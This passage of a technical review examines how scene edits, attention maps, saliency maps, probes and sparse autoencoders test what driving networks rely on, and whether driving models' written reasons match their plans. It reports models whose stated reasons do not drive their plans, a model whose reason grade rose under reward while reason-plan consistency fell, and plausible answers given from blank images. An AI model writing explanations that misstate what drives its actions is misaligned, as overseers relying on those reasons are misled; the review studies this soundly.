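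Halpern discusses a similar problem with a railway switch. An engineer sends a train along the right-hand track instead of the left, but the tracks rejoin, so the train would arrive either way. If we set the switch to the left while holding fixed the fact that the train never travels on the left-hand track, the train doesn't arrive, and moving the switch to the right seems to have caused its arrival. Halpern excludes this case because it is less normal than what actually happened. A tester can likewise mark edited scenes that no longer make sense and report them separately.

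To measure both effects, the tester can make one version where all other traffic is frozen and one where it responds to the removal. NAVSIM v2, for example, uses a car-following model to adjust each vehicle's speed to the traffic ahead. The result then depends on that model, and a camera-based test needs new images of every vehicle that moves. The tester may also have to change the recent past, because without the van the car would have left the scene several seconds earlier.

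An easier option is to test only objects that no other road user is responding to, such as a parked car on an otherwise empty street. But that limits the results to simple scenes.

### From the tested scenes to a rule

Philosophers distinguish actual causation, which concerns one event ("David's smoking caused his cancer"), from type causation, which concerns a general pattern ("smoking causes cancer"). An edited scene provides direct evidence only about actual causation in that scene.

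The choice of scenes can determine the overall result. Suppose a network responds to 90% of pedestrians at marked crossings and 10% elsewhere. Its response rate will be 74% on a test set where 80% of the scenes have marked crossings, but 26% if only 20% do.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* reports that training a planner to also recognise map features raised its overall collision rate from 0.59% to 0.89% but lowered its rate in turns from 2.25% to 0.78%. The overall rate suggests that the map training was harmful, but it mostly reflects straight driving because turns made up only about 13% of the test scenes.

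Löwens and colleagues found a similar difference between benchmarks. Their camera-based planner led the memory-based one by 26 points on Bench2Drive but by only 4 on a version of HUGSIM, whose 87 scenarios come from 12 mostly straight routes. A tester who used only HUGSIM could conclude that seeing the current traffic hardly matters.

A lack of response is also limited evidence. If a network doesn't respond to the pedestrian in any of 50 independent scenes, its true response rate could still be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence. With 300 such scenes, this upper limit falls to 1%. Neither limit applies to types of scene the test leaves out.

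The tester can fix this by deciding in advance which situations the claim should cover, sampling scenes randomly within each and reporting the results separately. Two road types, two lighting conditions and three speeds make 12 groups. At 50 scenes per group, the tester needs 600 scenes and at least 1,200 runs. Even then, each group's response rate has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. Searching for unusual failures takes fewer scenes, but it can't show how often they occur.

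Before concluding that a network does not respond to pedestrians, a tester should try scenes in which a pedestrian stands in the lane in clear view, the car has been moving steadily, and there is no other reason to stop. Such scenes are rare in recordings, so the tester will usually have to stage or simulate them.

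## Do attention maps, saliency maps and probes agree with interventions?

Attention maps, saliency maps and probes agree only partly with interventions. When a single road user affects the plan, it usually gets the most attention, but some objects whose removal doesn't change the plan also get high attention. Saliency maps and probes have similar problems. All three take less work than editing scenes, so they are most useful for choosing what to edit.

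*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) checked an attention map by intervention. Its network predicts steering from a front camera. The network divides the image into 200 positions and gives each one an attention weight, which scales that position's features before they reach the steering layers.

Kim and Canny grouped the areas of high attention into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time and kept those that affected the steering prediction. On one dataset 62% of the blobs had no real effect, and on another 58%. They explain that the attention layer has to let through anything that might matter, such as bushes where road signs often stand, and that later layers filter out what doesn't. Some of the discarded blobs may have mattered, for example if either of two lane lines was enough to keep the car in its lane, so that blacking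 out only one had no effect.

In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) tested a saliency map for PilotNet, NVIDIA's steering network, by moving pixels instead of masking them. The map highlights places where the network's layers respond strongly. Shifting the highlighted regions sideways changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole image, and shifting everything else had a much smaller effect. PilotNet therefore relies on something in those regions to steer. But the researchers had widened the regions by 30 pixels, so the road around the highlighted objects may explain part of the effect.

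*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022), the forerunner of PlanT 2.0, used attention to pick the most important vehicle in a scene, adding up each vehicle's attention weights across the whole network. A rule-based driver that received only the top-ranked vehicle at each moment reached 96.8% of its normal driving score, compared with 29.1% when it received only the nearest vehicle.

This is good evidence that attention can find the vehicle a driver needs to avoid, but it doesn't show that PlanT relies on that vehicle, because PlanT's own plan doesn't affect the score. Renz and colleagues also ranked vehicles by removal, which gave 82.8%, but on a different planner, so the figures don't show that attention is better than removal. The attention weights also couldn't have revealed reliance on a red light, because the light's state enters PlanT after the attention layers.

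### What each tool would have to show

| Tool | What it computes | What would make it evidence of reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | How much of each object's vector a layer mixes into its output | Removing objects with high weights moves the plan, and removing the others doesn't |
| Gradient saliency | How fast the output changes when each pixel changes slightly | Erasing highlighted objects moves the plan more than erasing similar objects elsewhere |
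| Probe | How well a small model can read a property from the internal state | Deleting the property from the internal state moves the plan |
| Sparse autoencoder | A set of features, few of them active at once, that together reproduce the internal state | Changing a feature moves the plan in the same way as the matching scene edit |

An attention layer gives each object a weight a and a value vector v, and outputs the weighted sum Σ a_i v_i. The weight alone doesn't determine the object's effect. Suppose v is a single number that sets how hard the car brakes:

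| Input | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Parked van | 0.8 | 3 |
| Lead car | 0.1 | 6 |
| Map | 0.1 | 0 |

The output is 2.4 + 0.6 + 0 = 3. Deleting the van raises the other two weights to 0.5 each, and the output is still 3. Deleting the lead car instead lowers the output to 2.7. Of the two vehicles, only the car affects the braking, even though the van has eight times its attention weight.

Planners also have several layers, and the objects' vectors mix in each one. A method called attention rollout tries to follow this mixing. It averages the attention weights in each layer into a matrix A, adds the identity matrix I for information that skips the layer, and multiplies the results:

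Rollout = (A_L + I) · … · (A_2 + I) · (A_1 + I)

L is the number of layers. Rollout still leaves out the values, so it has the same weakness as a single weight.

### Attention compared with object removal

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez made the direct comparison that the 2022 test lacked. They removed objects from more than 80,000 CARLA scenes, using PlanT 2.0, and checked whether three attention scores picked out the same relevant objects as the removal test. The scores were last-layer attention, attention weights summed over all layers, and attention rollout.

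They ranked the objects by score, found the first one whose score was more than β times the next, and selected that object and everything above it. With scores of 6, 5, 2 and 1.9, a β of 1.1 selects only the first object, while a β of 2 selects the first two. If no drop is large enough, the rule selects nothing.

The last-layer score did worst at every β. Summing found more of the relevant objects than rollout but also selected more irrelevant ones. The table gives the results for the sum. Recall is the share of relevant objects that the rule selected, and precision is the share of selected objects that were relevant.

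| Road | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object selected | Precision, two objects selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, one lane per direction | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% | 25.8% |
| Straight, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| Junction, one lane per direction | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Junction, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

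The recall figures use a β of 1.1 and the precision figures use a β of 2, the best setting for each, so no single version of the method achieved both.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that PlanT's attention tends to be highest on the vehicle directly ahead because PlanT learned from PDM-Lite, which sets its speed by that vehicle. Using attention to find the vehicles that matter works on a single-lane road. At one junction, however, attention was highest on a car ahead that was already leaving, and the method missed a car crossing the ego vehicle's path. Removing the crossing car changed the plan, so PlanT did rely on it.

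The recall of about 48% is weaker evidence against attention than it seems. With a β of 1.1, a small drop after the top-ranked object ends the selection, so the rule probably selects just one object in most scenes. Selecting one of two relevant objects gives a recall of 50%, so the result would be about the same even if attention nearly always ranked the two relevant objects first and second. Reporting how often they took the top two places would show whether attention ranks them correctly.

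The low precision is harder to explain away, but part of it may come from the reference. Selecting an object with a moderate effect counts as a false alarm if that effect falls below the strict noise floor. So does selecting an object that would matter if another one weren't already making the car stop. Precision also depends on how many scenes contain a relevant object, since every selection in a scene without one is wrong.

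All the results come from one planner with perfect object lists, and a network that learned from human drivers might distribute its attention differently. But a precision of 18% to 52% is too low to treat high attention as proof that PlanT relies on an object.

### Gradient maps and their sanity checks

The simplest saliency map is the gradient ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the output S changes when a pixel x changes slightly. It can miss an important feature if the network's response is already at its maximum. Suppose a network brakes with strength min(1, 2x), where x is the brightness of a red light. At x = 1, dimming the light slightly doesn't change the braking, so the gradient is zero, although removing the light would release the brakes completely.

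Integrated gradients address this by adding up gradients on the way from a baseline input x̄, often a black image, to the real one:

IG = (x − x̄) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

With a baseline of 0, the red light now gets a score of 1, which is its full effect on braking. But the score depends on the baseline, and a black image is a poor substitute for an empty road.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained classifiers on randomly shuffled labels. A map that stays the same in either test can't explain what the network learned.

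Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps change when a network's trained weights are replaced with random ones. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, produced almost the same map with trained or random weights. With integrated gradients, the positive and negative signs changed almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which learns nothing, produces pictures much like some saliency maps. A map that outlines the cars and lane markings in a street may therefore depend little on what the driving network has learned.

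*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of these checks depends on the task. When the researchers combined several objects in one image and trained the network to classify only one of them, guided backpropagation passed too. A method that fails a check on one task may therefore still be valid on another, and a particular map can be wrong even if the method passes.

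Driving researchers still use saliency maps. *TuringPAI* (2026) applies integrated gradients to two versions of a driving model in two scenes, each with seven cameras. In one scene, only one version's map clearly highlights a vulnerable road user at the front left. The paper describes this as a possible extra cue. Erasing that person and rerunning both versions would test whether either version relies on the cue.

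A strange-looking map isn't good evidence against a network either. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (2024) reports that a camera-based network called CIL++ can drive perfectly even when people can't make sense of its activation maps. The researchers made the maps more intuitive by training the network's attention to match masks of vehicles, pedestrians, signs and lane markings. A sensible map from a network trained this way is partly a result of the masks, so it needs a removal test as much as any other map.

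### Maps made by covering the image

Some saliency methods run many small interventions instead of using gradients. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, divide the images from six cameras into regions and search for those that matter most to a planned trajectory. A set of regions S scores highly if keeping only S preserves the plan and removing S changes it:

F(S) = −λ₁ ‖ŷ(S) − ŷ‖ + λ₂ ‖ŷ(all except S) − ŷ‖

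Here ŷ is the original plan, and ŷ(S) is the plan when a fixed value covers everything outside S. The first term helps exclude regions that merely disturb the network when covered.

The maps were tested on three planners by covering image regions from most to least important (deletion) and by revealing them in the same order (insertion). If a map is good, the plan breaks down quickly under deletion and recovers quickly under insertion. To produce a map, RISE covers random parts of the image, while EAGLE runs a fuller search.

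| Planner | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | RISE | 0.652 | 0.424 | 320 s |
| BridgeAD | New method | 0.769 | 0.210 | 268 s |
| BridgeAD | EAGLE | 0.813 | 0.151 | 1,289 s |
| UniAD | RISE | 0.735 | 0.340 | 1,539 s |
| UniAD | New method | 0.776 | 0.154 | 1,270 s |
| UniAD | EAGLE | 0.876 | 0.153 | 6,361 s |

The test favors the two search methods because they choose regions by covering parts of the image, and the test covers parts in the same way. The scores also can't show whether the network responded to losing sight of a car or to the covering itself. The maps take 21 minutes per UniAD sample, so a tester might do better to erase a few objects properly.

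### Why a network may not use what a probe can read

A probe might decode a traffic light's colour from a driving network's internal state with 95% accuracy. The planning layers still might not use the colour, because image features preserve many details that don't affect the plan.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed deleting the property and measuring what changes. They train a linear probe, which finds a direction w in the internal state h that reveals the property, and remove that direction:

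h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

They then train a new probe on what remains and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions, since any large deletion can do damage.

They tried this on BERT, a language model that predicts words, by deleting information about grammatical properties and names. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

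| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed word class | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad word class | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe could identify fairly well where phrases start, but deleting this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, deletion lowered accuracy only from 57.7% to 56.9%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion.

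To apply this to driving, a tester would delete the light's colour from the network's internal state and rerun the planning layers. If the car still planned to stop at red lights, that would be evidence that those layers don't need the colour in the form the probe reads, though a nonlinear trace of the colour could remain. The deletion might also remove information about stopped cars, because red lights and stopped cars occur together in the training data. Elazar and colleagues check for such side effects by giving the model the deleted property back and retraining its final layers. If performance doesn't recover, the deletion removed something else too.

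A tester can also strengthen a property instead of deleting it. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) added a probe's direction to a model's internal state, and the model's description of a street changed from one traffic barrel to a pair of cones. This shows that the direction can affect the text, but not that it affects a driving plan or that the model makes much use of it at its normal strength.

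*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* uses probes to read out where driving networks predict other vehicles will go, then measures how changing those predictions affects the plan. The networks gave less weight to clearly irrelevant vehicles but did not give more weight to dangerous ones early enough before near-collisions. When the researchers made the internal predictions more accurate, the plans became safer, so the planners use these predictions. The simulated scenes contained no traffic lights, so the result covers only responses to vehicles.

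### Features inside a camera-based planner

A probe looks for a property that someone has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder finds its own features, by learning to rebuild an internal state x from a few active features z:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x)),  x̂ = W_dec z

TopK keeps only the largest values, ReLU sets negative ones to zero, and training brings x̂ close to x. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 384 features, at most 24 of them active at once, on a planner with a single front camera. The planner makes its decision from one vector, which initially holds the route command and the car's recent motion and is then updated with information from the image.

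Groups of these features matched the route command with 98.3% accuracy. This is little evidence about the camera, because the vector already contained the command at the start. The researchers therefore ran 9,000 images with every combination of three route commands and two motion histories, and measured what made the features vary.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route command | 26.1% |
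| Recent motion | 24.0% |
| Command and motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5% |

The image's direct share of 14.3% describes the features, not how much the plan depends on vision, since a small change in one feature could stop the car. The share also depends on the chosen histories, which were a stationary car and one moving at about 6 m/s. If the two speeds had been closer, the share for motion would have been lower and the image's share higher.

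Gagvani and colleagues then edited images while keeping the other inputs fixed. For example, they turned 193 green lights red and added 145 pedestrians and 46 stop signs. In one scene, turning the lights red changed the plan from proceeding to stopping completely. Some edits went wrong, including one that added a stop sign in an odd place and deleted parked cars.

They also strengthened each feature without changing the image and measured how much the planner's braking changed. If a red light causes braking through a feature, that feature should become more active when the light turns red, and strengthening it should cause braking. The direction of a feature's response to the edit matched the direction of its effect on braking in 61% of cases. The correlation between the two was 0.172, so the response explains only about 3% of the variation in the effect on braking.

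Correlations in unedited scenes were no better at predicting a feature's effect. The sign of a feature's correlation with braking matched the direction of its effect on braking for 56.7% of features, when guessing would give about 50%. For path curvature, the figure was 40.3%. Many features probably have effects close to zero, where the direction is mostly noise. Some had much more consistent effects, and strengthening the best braking feature increased braking in all 64 scenes tested.

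*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) traces which of these features influence which parts of the score in GTRS, a planner that scores candidate trajectories. A developer can then set an unwanted feature to zero in every scene without retraining the planner, but should first use edited scenes to check that the feature doesn't also carry useful information.

### Following an erased object through Alpamayo 1

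Panda and colleagues used their edited images to compare Alpamayo 1's internal state at each layer with and without an object in the scene. In the language model, the two states hardly differed for the first 15 of 36 layers. After that, erasing a bus made a clear difference, erasing a truck made a smaller one, and erasing a car or bicycle made almost none.

The language model then passes its result to a separate part that generates the trajectory. The researchers measured the change in the last vector before this handoff, and the change in the error of the model's best trajectory. They split each measure at its median, which gives four groups:

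| Change at the handoff | Change in trajectory error | Share of erased objects |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 33.0% |
| Small | Small | 33.1% |
| Large | Small | 16.9% |
| Small | Large | 16.9% |

They call the last group "silent" and conclude that these objects influence the plan without going through the handoff vector. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Splitting two unrelated measures at their medians would put about 25% of objects in each group, so a sizeable silent group would appear whenever the measures are only weakly correlated. Sampling noise could also cause large changes in error after an edit that barely affected the model.

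The logit lens, a common tool that translates an internal state into the words it would produce, failed to show whether an object was present. Erasing an object changed the probability of its name by only about 0.00001, and for buses the probability rose. Panda and colleagues infer that the model doesn't represent objects as words at any layer.

Activation patching would directly test whether a pedestrian affects the plan through the handoff vector. Suppose the model plans to cover 16 m with the pedestrian in the image and 30 m with the pedestrian edited out. The tester reruns the model on the original image but replaces its handoff vector with the one from the edited image. If the plan lengthens to 29 m, nearly all of the pedestrian's influence can pass through that vector. If it stays at 16 m, the influence must take another route.

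### Where the cheaper tools help

Attention weights require no extra runs, and a single backward pass gives a gradient for every pixel. Removing 20 objects one at a time takes 20 extra runs. Those runs hardly matter for planners that take object lists as input. The 2022 PlanT needed 11 milliseconds per plan, so removing 20 objects from each of 80,000 scenes would take about five hours. Attention weights and gradients save much more work with camera video, where each removal needs carefully edited images.

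Maps also cover the whole scene, including things a tester might not think to erase. PilotNet's map highlighted bushes at the edge of the road and a partly hidden construction vehicle of a type that was probably not in its training data. A tester who removed only cars and pedestrians would not detect that a network relies on bushes to steer.

An attribution map can help identify risky plans even if nobody has tested whether it shows what the network relies on. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* uses three simple statistics, such as how concentrated the map is, to predict which plans will collide. Given one plan that collides and one that doesn't, the statistics rank the colliding plan as riskier 77% of the time, compared with 55% to 64% for rankings based on the number and layout of objects in the scene. Flagging the tenth of plans ranked riskiest caught about 40% of those with the largest errors,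 four times as many as flagging at random. The maps are currently too slow to compute for real-time use, but a developer could use them to choose recordings for closer study.

To test reliance, the tester can erase the three objects the map ranks highest in each scene, plus a few chosen at random from the rest. The random erasures show how often an object with a low rank still affects the plan. If 6 of 300 low-ranked objects change the plan when erased, the map misses about 2% of the low-ranked objects. With 17 low-ranked objects per scene, that is about one missed object in every three scenes.

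## Do the reasons a driving model writes match what scene edits reveal?

The reasons a driving model writes only partly match what scene edits reveal. When testers erase an object that a model gave as its reason, the object drops out of the written reason, but the new plan doesn't always match the new reason. Rewriting the reason also changes the plan much less than blanking the cameras does, and for some models the presence of text affects the plan more than what the text means.

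### How a written reason reaches the plan

A vision-language-action model such as Alpamayo-1.5 writes a sentence before it plans, for example that it will slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing. This implies that the plan depends on the stated reason and that the pedestrian causes the model to slow down. A tester can check the first by editing the sentence and the second by erasing the pedestrian from the scene.

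Both claims can be false. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that Alpamayo's trajectory generator has access to the images, the car's past motion and the prompt as well as the written reason. Information about the pedestrian can therefore reach the plan without passing through the written reason. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes some other designs in which the text and the plan come from the same image features and the plan doesn't explicitly depend on the text.

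The training text is another reason for caution. NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes 700,000 clips with written reasons, some by people and most by AI models such as GPT-5. The labellers looked for causes in the two seconds before a decision and used the next six seconds to see what the driver did. The model thus learns to write a plausible reason for a human driver's action, and that reason may differ from what the model's own plan relies on.

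The labelling rules also give priority to the immediate cause. If a car stops behind another car at a red light, the labeller should name the car ahead, not the light. A model trained on these labels would probably name the car ahead even if the model's plan depended only on the light.

### The developers' case for written reasons

NVIDIA's researchers argue that written reasons help people understand a decision and could let a monitor check it before the car acts. Developers can also grade the text during training. On difficult recordings, a small version of their model that wrote reasons had an error of 0.868 m, versus 0.994 m for one trained only on trajectories. In 75 simulated scenarios, it left the road in 11% of runs, versus 17% for the trajectory-only version.

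These are good reasons to train with text, but they don't show that the finished model uses its text to plan. Learning to name a construction barrier may improve the image features that the planner uses anyway. Producing the text also takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds the model needs for each plan.

### Editing the reason

Manalu and colleagues directly tested whether four driving models' plans depend on the reasons the models write. They kept the images and the car's motion the same, replaced each model's written reason, and had the model plan again.

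| Edit | What the model receives instead of its own reason |
|---|---|
| Delete | No text |
| Filler | Dots and line breaks of the same length |
| Swap | A decision from another scene, such as accelerating instead of slowing for speed bumps |
| Mistake | A language model's rewrite with a different decision, such as nudging right instead of left |
| Negate | A fixed template that reverses the decision, such as driving on instead of stopping for a pedestrian |

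The researchers then subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For example, if a mistake moves the plan by 0.9 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, the remaining effect is 0.6 m. The table shows the average effect in metres, with the effect of blanking the cameras for comparison. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are the two sets of recordings.

| Model and recordings | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
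|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION need some text in the usual place, but its meaning matters much less. Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its reason moves the plan barely more than paraphrasing it does, while a wrong reason moves the plan by about half a metre. The images and the car's motion seem to be enough for the model to plan without a reason.

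Manalu and colleagues say the two Alpamayo models differ only in Alpamayo-1.5's extra reinforcement learning. That training may have strengthened the link between the model's written reasons and its plan.

In Alpamayo-1.5, the largest effect of changing the meaning of the written reasoning is 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues call the coupling between reasoning and plan weak, but blanking every camera is an extreme comparison. A better one is how far the plan would move if the model followed the edited sentence. Changing a nudge from half a metre right to half a metre left would move the car by at most 1 m, so an average of 0.64 m could mean that the model followed the edit. Changing a stop to driving on can move the plan by many metres, and 0.64 m would then be a weak response. The results would be easier to interpret if the paper reported these edits separately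 and gave the direction the plan moved.

Ignoring a false sentence can also be safer. If the cameras show a pedestrian on the crossing and the edited text describes a clear path, the car should still stop. But a model that ignores the text and stops is planning from the images, so its written reason doesn't fully explain the plan.

In *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), replacing Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with reasons for incompatible manoeuvres left its plan unchanged. That test used only one scene, so the result doesn't rule out an average effect of half a metre over hundreds of scenes.

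### Does the plan go in the stated direction?

Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited reasons with the plans that followed. In scenes where the text mentioned a move left or right, they checked which side the planned trajectory ended on.

| Model and recordings | Plans that ended on the stated side | Median sideways gap between "left" and "right" plans |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
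| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance. But the plan's endpoint is a poor test of a nudge, because NVIDIA defines a nudge as a temporary sideways move to give an obstacle more room. A car that nudges half a metre right around a truck may be back in the middle of its lane when the plan ends 6.4 seconds later. If the road also bends gently left, with a radius of 1 km, a car at 10 m/s ends about 2 m to the left of its original heading. The test would then count a correctly executed right nudge as a contradiction.

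Bends alone would explain why the medians for "left" and "right" almost coincide in Alpamayo-1.5 only if they happened to offset the nudges. More likely, the cars had returned to their lanes by the end of the plan or never made the nudges. Measuring the car's distance from the centre of its lane as it passes the obstacle would distinguish these possibilities. AutoVLA's 7 m gap suggests that many of its cases were turns, for which the endpoint is a much fairer test.

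AutoVLA's high agreement between text and plan doesn't show that the plan follows the text either. The model also receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, and the text and the plan can each follow that instruction separately. In the editing test, most changes to the meaning of AutoVLA's text had little effect on its plan.

Developers can directly train a model's reasons and plans to agree. In tests on a small model, NVIDIA graded each reason by how well it matched the labeller's reason for the human driver's action. Rewarding only this grade raised it from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but consistency between the model's reason and its plan fell from 0.62 to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model can therefore earn a better grade without explaining its own plan any better. Adding a reward for consistency raised the consistency score to 0.85, but that score can't show whether the plan came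 to follow the text or the text came to describe the plan.

### Erasing the object the model named

Manalu and colleagues tested whether the models' reasons change with the scene. In 425 cases across AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models, they erased the object that the model had given as its reason, then had the model write a new reason and plan again. The new text never treated the erased object as still present or relevant.

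The plans were less consistent. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of its lane. When the researchers erased the truck, the model wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its planned path barely changed. The researchers compared texts and plans by hand and gave examples instead of a rate, so we don't know how common such mismatches are.

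The change in the text after the edit is encouraging, but it shows only that the model describes what is visible. A model that cited any visible vehicle as its reason would also stop mentioning it once that vehicle was erased. To test whether the stated reason identifies what the plan relies on, the tester would also need to erase a similar object that the model didn't mention.

Suppose erasing the named object moves the plan by 0.5 m on average. The text is a useful guide to what the model relies on if erasing the other object moves the plan by only 0.1 m, but a poor one if that also moves it by 0.5 m. This check matters most when the stated reason is a pedestrian, because Alpamayo-1.5 seldom responded when Yang and colleagues erased one.

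### Planning without the reason

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) propose that current training produces written reasoning as a by-product that doesn't determine the plan. They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis. They trained versions of the same vision-language model with different inputs and outputs.

| Writes a reason | Camera images | Motion and route | Closed-loop score |
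|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 92.4 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 92.6 |
| No | No | Yes | 92.5 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 79.2 |

Removing the reason and the images hardly changed the score, while removing the car's motion and route lowered it considerably. As Manalu and colleagues point out, separately trained models may learn to plan in different ways, so this comparison can't show whether a model that writes reasons uses them. Song and colleagues also ran a more direct test. They replaced the trained model's stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene, and the score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. The plans may still have changed, because two different plans can earn similar scores.

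The model's text and plan conflicted most clearly when Song and colleagues edited the motion history. They mirrored its sideways component, so a car that had been moving left appeared to have been moving right. In every case they inspected, the model wrote a correct reason for the original manoeuvre, then planned to go the other way.

This is strong evidence for the models they trained, but Alpamayo-1.5's response to edited reasons suggests that the hypothesis doesn't hold fully for every model. Song and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning didn't repair the link between the text and the plan, but they rewarded accurate positions and speeds and the correct answer format, not whether the plan followed the text.

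### Convincing answers without images

A model can give a reason that sounds well grounded even when it has no usable images. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, which tests vision-language models with questions about traffic scenes. When the researchers replaced the images with black ones, GPT-4o's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how objects were moving went from 59.0% to 59.5%. Its score on open-ended questions about planning fell only from 75.8 to 73.2 out of 100.

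The questions named the camera and the object's position in the image, which made the answers easier to guess. Not every model did as well, and the accuracy of the largest Qwen2-VL model fell from 60.0% to 23.5%. These 12 models are now old, and they answered questions instead of planning trajectories. The test still shows why a plausible explanation isn't evidence that a model used the images.

Models that answer causal questions accurately don't necessarily plan well either. Across the 13 models that Chembu and colleagues tested, the correlation between accuracy on causal questions and trajectory error was only −0.1.

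### Training a model to question its plan

Some developers try to make the text matter more. In *Counterfactual VLA*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a model, CF-VLA, to write a short schedule of actions, such as "accelerate" followed by "keep speed". The model can then write about what would happen if it followed the schedule, correct the schedule and plan a trajectory. *Intend, Reflect, Refine* (2026) describes a related model, ELF-VLA, which learns from a teacher model's diagnoses of its failures.

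To create the training examples, Peng and colleagues looked for scenes where the model planned badly from its own schedule but better from the correct one. A larger model then wrote an explanation of what was wrong with the original schedule.

The plan clearly depends on the schedule. When the researchers gave an earlier version of the model the correct schedule, its error fell from 0.84 to 0.48 m. They derived that schedule from the human driver's future path, so it revealed part of the answer, but it could reduce the error only if the model used it.

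The written reflection contributes much less. The table gives the error of the best of six sampled plans and the average error of all six.

| Version | Best plan | Average of six plans |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 0.841 m | 1.622 m |
| Extra training on the same scenes, without reflections | 0.791 m | 1.504 m |
| CF-VLA, reflection switched off | 0.790 m | 1.489 m |
| CF-VLA, reflects when it chooses to | 0.765 m | 1.561 m |
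| CF-VLA, always reflects | 0.932 m | 2.114 m |

When CF-VLA writes no reflection, its best plan keeps about two-thirds of its improvement, and its average plan is slightly better. Extra training on the selected scenes without any reflections gives almost the same result. Forcing the model to reflect every time makes its plans worse than they were before the extra training. Reflections can therefore change the plan, but they don't always improve it.

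CF-VLA's counterfactuals change what the car might do but not the scene. If the model writes that it should slow down for a pedestrian, a tester still has to erase the pedestrian from the scene to find out whether the correction depended on them.
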